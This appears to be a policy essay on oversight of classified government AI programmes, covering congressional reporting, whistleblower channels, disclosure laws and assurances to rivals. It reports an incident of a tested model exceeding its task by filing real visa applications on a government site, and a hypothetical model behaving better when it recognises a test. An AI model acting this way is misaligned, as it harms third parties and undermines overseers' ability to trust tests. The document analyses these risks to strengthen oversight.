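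A single failure can look like an accident, so incident reports help by letting other developers look for the same behaviour in their own models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model it was testing was supposed to fill in a practice form. When that form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them.

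Compartmentalisation makes it harder to notice when the same problem occurs in several programmes. Suppose ten secret programmes run copies of one model, and each copy works around a restriction once. Each team might fix its own problem and move on. Only someone with access to all ten programmes could see the pattern, and only if the teams had reported what happened.

Testers must also feel free to report bad news, which was not passed on well in the A-12 programme. In a speech on AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a "wartime approach to people and policies" that block progress, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He has set up a team that can waive testing and other requirements not imposed by law. His January 2026 strategy also stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".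 Slow approvals are a problem. ChatGPT, for example, took months to reach the Pentagon's own website. But a junior engineer could reasonably conclude from these policies that her superiors would rather not hear about an awkward test result.

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to set a standard method for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found a gap in this law, which defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year and excludes systems still in research or testing. Ruth Halloran's sonar model would be exempt on both grounds, and the most capable model in the building might be exempt too.

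The offices that could fill the gap are small. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI has had that job since 2022 but was still mostly unstaffed in February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has a $10 million budget and no permanent head, and it has stopped publishing its research (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026).

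### Safeguards and their price

Researchers have proposed safeguards mostly for companies, but a government could apply them to its own centralised project. The table lists the main safeguards. The drawbacks it lists are largely inferences about how such a project would work. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

| Safeguard | Proposed by | Likely cost to a state project |
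|---|---|---|
| Test each model for scheming before staff start using it | Stix and colleagues | A delay with every new version |
| Have a separate board and team supervise internal use | Stix and colleagues | More people who know the secret, and arguments with the programme's managers |
| Give staff different levels of access according to need | Stix and colleagues | Slower work, and fewer people who might notice a fault |
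| Audit any removal of a model's built-in limits | Patell and Guest | Extra steps when officers are in a hurry |
| Give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access | AI Futures Project | The end of secrecy about what the model can do |
| Publish a safety case and let staff criticise it openly | AI Futures Project | Rivals and voters learn about the project's doubts |

A separate team of cleared testers may offer the best trade-off between safety and secrecy. Suppose a programme of 60 people, 30 of whom test the model, clears another 200 testers. On the earlier assumptions, the chance of finding the fault rises from 45% to 99%. By Grimes's formula for leaks, the chance of exposure within five years rises from 0.1% to 0.5% at the lower leak rate, and from 7% to 27% at the higher one. Both formulas are crude, but at the lower rate the programme gets much better testing for very little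 extra risk. At the higher rate, its leaders would have to decide whether the added safety justified a roughly one-in-four chance of losing the secret.

### Reports to Congress

Section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code sets out what the Pentagon must tell Congress about special access programmes:

1. Before a new programme starts, the Pentagon notifies the defence committees and waits 30 days. These are the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber.
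2. By 1 February each year, it reports on new programmes, explaining why each needs special access and what it will probably cost.
3. By 1 March, it reports on all its programmes, with a short description, the main milestones and the costs of each.
4. If the Secretary of Defense decides that including some of this information would harm national security, he can waive the requirement. He must then give the information, and his reasons, to the chair and ranking member of each defence committee.

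Those are the eight people who must hear about a waived programme, though Pentagon policy allows a few more.

The reports are a good way for Congress to learn that a programme exists and costs too much. They need not describe how an AI system behaved in tests, so a member would have to know enough to ask. Congress can also cut off funding, but members cannot explain a secret objection to voters or consult experts who lack clearance. The law would have applied to the Corvane 9 model only once the work became a special access programme. For several months before that, officials and the company kept quiet about the model by agreement, and section 119 did not require them to tell Congress.

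Different rules apply when the government uses a system for covert action, meaning secret efforts to influence events abroad. The president must normally tell the intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving an operation, and before it begins. In "extraordinary circumstances" he can tell only eight congressional leaders. If he gives no prior notice, he must explain himself "in a timely fashion", a phrase that presidents and Congress have interpreted differently. Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could leave most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

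Congress recently added a more useful rule for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must now tell the defence committees within 30 days if it waives the senior review in Directive 3000.09, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, so a committee could at least disclose that a waiver exists.

### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

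Suppose that Leila Moradi, who runs Corvane's safety tests, comes to suspect that Corvane 9 behaves better when it recognises a test, and her managers disagree. She has several lawful options:

- She can complain to the Pentagon officials who run the contract.
- She can go to the Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog who accepts classified complaints. The Secretary of Defense can stop an investigation to protect national security, but the inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days.
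- If the work belongs to an intelligence agency, she can report an "urgent concern". The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.
- She can tell a member of Congress who has access to the programme, following the security rules. If the programme is waived, very few members qualify, and she may not know who they are.

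These channels depend heavily on the officials who run them. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump for about three weeks past the deadline, although an inspector general had found it credible. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

Various laws forbid employers from taking away Moradi's clearance or otherwise punishing her for using the proper channels. But courts rarely examine the reasons for a clearance decision, and she cannot do her job without a clearance. The definition of an urgent concern also excludes differences of opinion about policy, and officials could argue that a dispute over how much testing is enough falls under that exclusion. She can't show her evidence to an uncleared AI researcher, who might be able to tell her in an afternoon whether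 she is right, and she risks prison if she goes to a newspaper.

Kokotajlo suspects that a developer with bad intentions would brief the president early, because a president who already knew the secret would probably see a whistleblower as a traitor.

### What companies must disclose

No law clearly requires AI companies to make public disclosures about their classified work. California and New York require developers of frontier models to publish some safety information, but California's law lets companies remove details to protect national security, and a state could not force a company to reveal federal secrets. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

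These laws may still apply to a model before it becomes secret. Stix and colleagues studied more than 20 American and European legal texts, including some that had not passed, and found that most could be read to cover a model that a company uses only internally. Corvane might therefore have had to disclose something in the first three months, before officials could classify the work. That would depend largely on how a court interpreted "deploy".

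After Anthropic's disclosure in October, the White House's new AI task force told companies to report such incidents immediately and put Emil Michael of the Pentagon in charge of designing the process. Hoefer notes that the accompanying guidance from three federal agencies is voluntary. Michael also oversees much of the Pentagon's AI work and has threatened companies that do not cooperate with it. If a model failed on a classified network, its maker would report the failure to its own customer, and the public might never hear of it.

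### The Steering Committee and the Super Intelligence Force

Congress ordered the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the committee to prepare for systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI. The committee must forecast the technology, study what rivals are doing, and propose limits on the systems' use and ways for people to override them.

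The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Three of the four under secretaries who oversee special access programmes are members, so between them they may know about secret AI work that their colleagues do not. The law gives the committee no power to stop a programme and no staff or budget of its own, and it requires only one meeting every three months.

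Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth in March about the committee's importance for competition with China, according to his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed, though the Pentagon had no duty to announce it. The report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

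President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has been busier, but it deals mainly with companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Michael and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, AP reported. At their first meeting, on 15 October, they adopted a charter that runs until 12 February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

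At that meeting, the task force commissioned a study of AI risks, including "model control and accountability", but discussed no new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It also set up committees on incident reports, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

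The Force most recently produced a timetable for carrying out the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. It is unclear whether the auditors will examine the models that companies adapt for classified networks. The Pentagon would have to grant them clearances and a need-to-know.

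### Secret programmes in Britain

British law has no equivalent of section 119, so ministers have more freedom to keep military programmes from Parliament. In the 1970s Labour and Conservative governments spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a secret upgrade to the country's nuclear missiles, and did not tell Parliament until January 1980. A committee of nine members of Parliament now oversees the intelligence agencies and can see secret material, but ministers may withhold some of it. An official who leaks to the press cannot argue in court that the leak served the public interest.

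Britain is stronger in testing AI. Its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. The extra money helps only with models the institute is allowed to see, and American officials have already asked companies to hold some back.

### Promises to rivals

A secret lead could also be dangerous because of what other governments believe about it. Patell and Guest consider what might happen if a rival came to believe that AI would soon give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the lasting ability to get its way in everything. The rival might attack or sabotage the American project to prevent this, even at some risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may be impossible, but a rival could act on the suspicion alone. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game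 Go, as a sign of American state power, although a company had built it.

The rival would have to estimate three probabilities: that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, and that Americans would use it to destroy the rival's independence. With invented figures of 50%, 40% and 50%, the danger is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%

Suppose the rival would risk a war if it put the danger at 8% or more. Persuading it that the last probability was only 35% would reduce its estimate of the danger to 7%, so a promise of restraint could prevent a war even if the rival didn't fully believe it. Secrecy makes the second probability hard to estimate. If a false rumour of a breakthrough raised that estimate from 40% to 60%, the rival would again put the danger above 10%.

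Patell and Guest propose barring waived status for weapons that the Pentagon develops with the help of powerful AI. All members of the defence committees could then learn about them, and more people could object to using them aggressively. Patell and Guest also suggest a pledge to use such weapons only in response to aggression, and a role in diplomacy for the under secretary for policy, who helps oversee special access programmes.

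These steps would reassure a rival government only a little, because it would not see the briefings to Congress, and a later Secretary of Defense could restore waivers unless Congress had banned them by law. Patell and Guest also acknowledge that announcing the change might suggest that new AI weapons were coming, and so increase the fear it was meant to reduce.

They doubt that a rival would fully believe such promises, because the United States would make them before it had a decisive advantage and would have to keep them afterwards. An aggressive government would keep its word only if it stood to lose more than it gained by breaking it. With a decisive advantage, it could gain enormously and might lose little, because American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary and other countries may no longer be able to retaliate.

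Spending money in advance to show good faith does not solve this. If the government has already spent *S*, it ends up with *G* − *S* by breaking its promise and −*S* by keeping it, so it still does better by breaking it. A president who intends to keep the promise may also be succeeded by one who does not.

Full reassurance would require proof that no undisclosed AI system existed anywhere in the United States, which might mean tracking huge numbers of chips to rule out secret data centres. One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is to keep many American AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. American researchers could still use the chips remotely. They think Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today, and an aggressive government with powerful AI might take the chips back.
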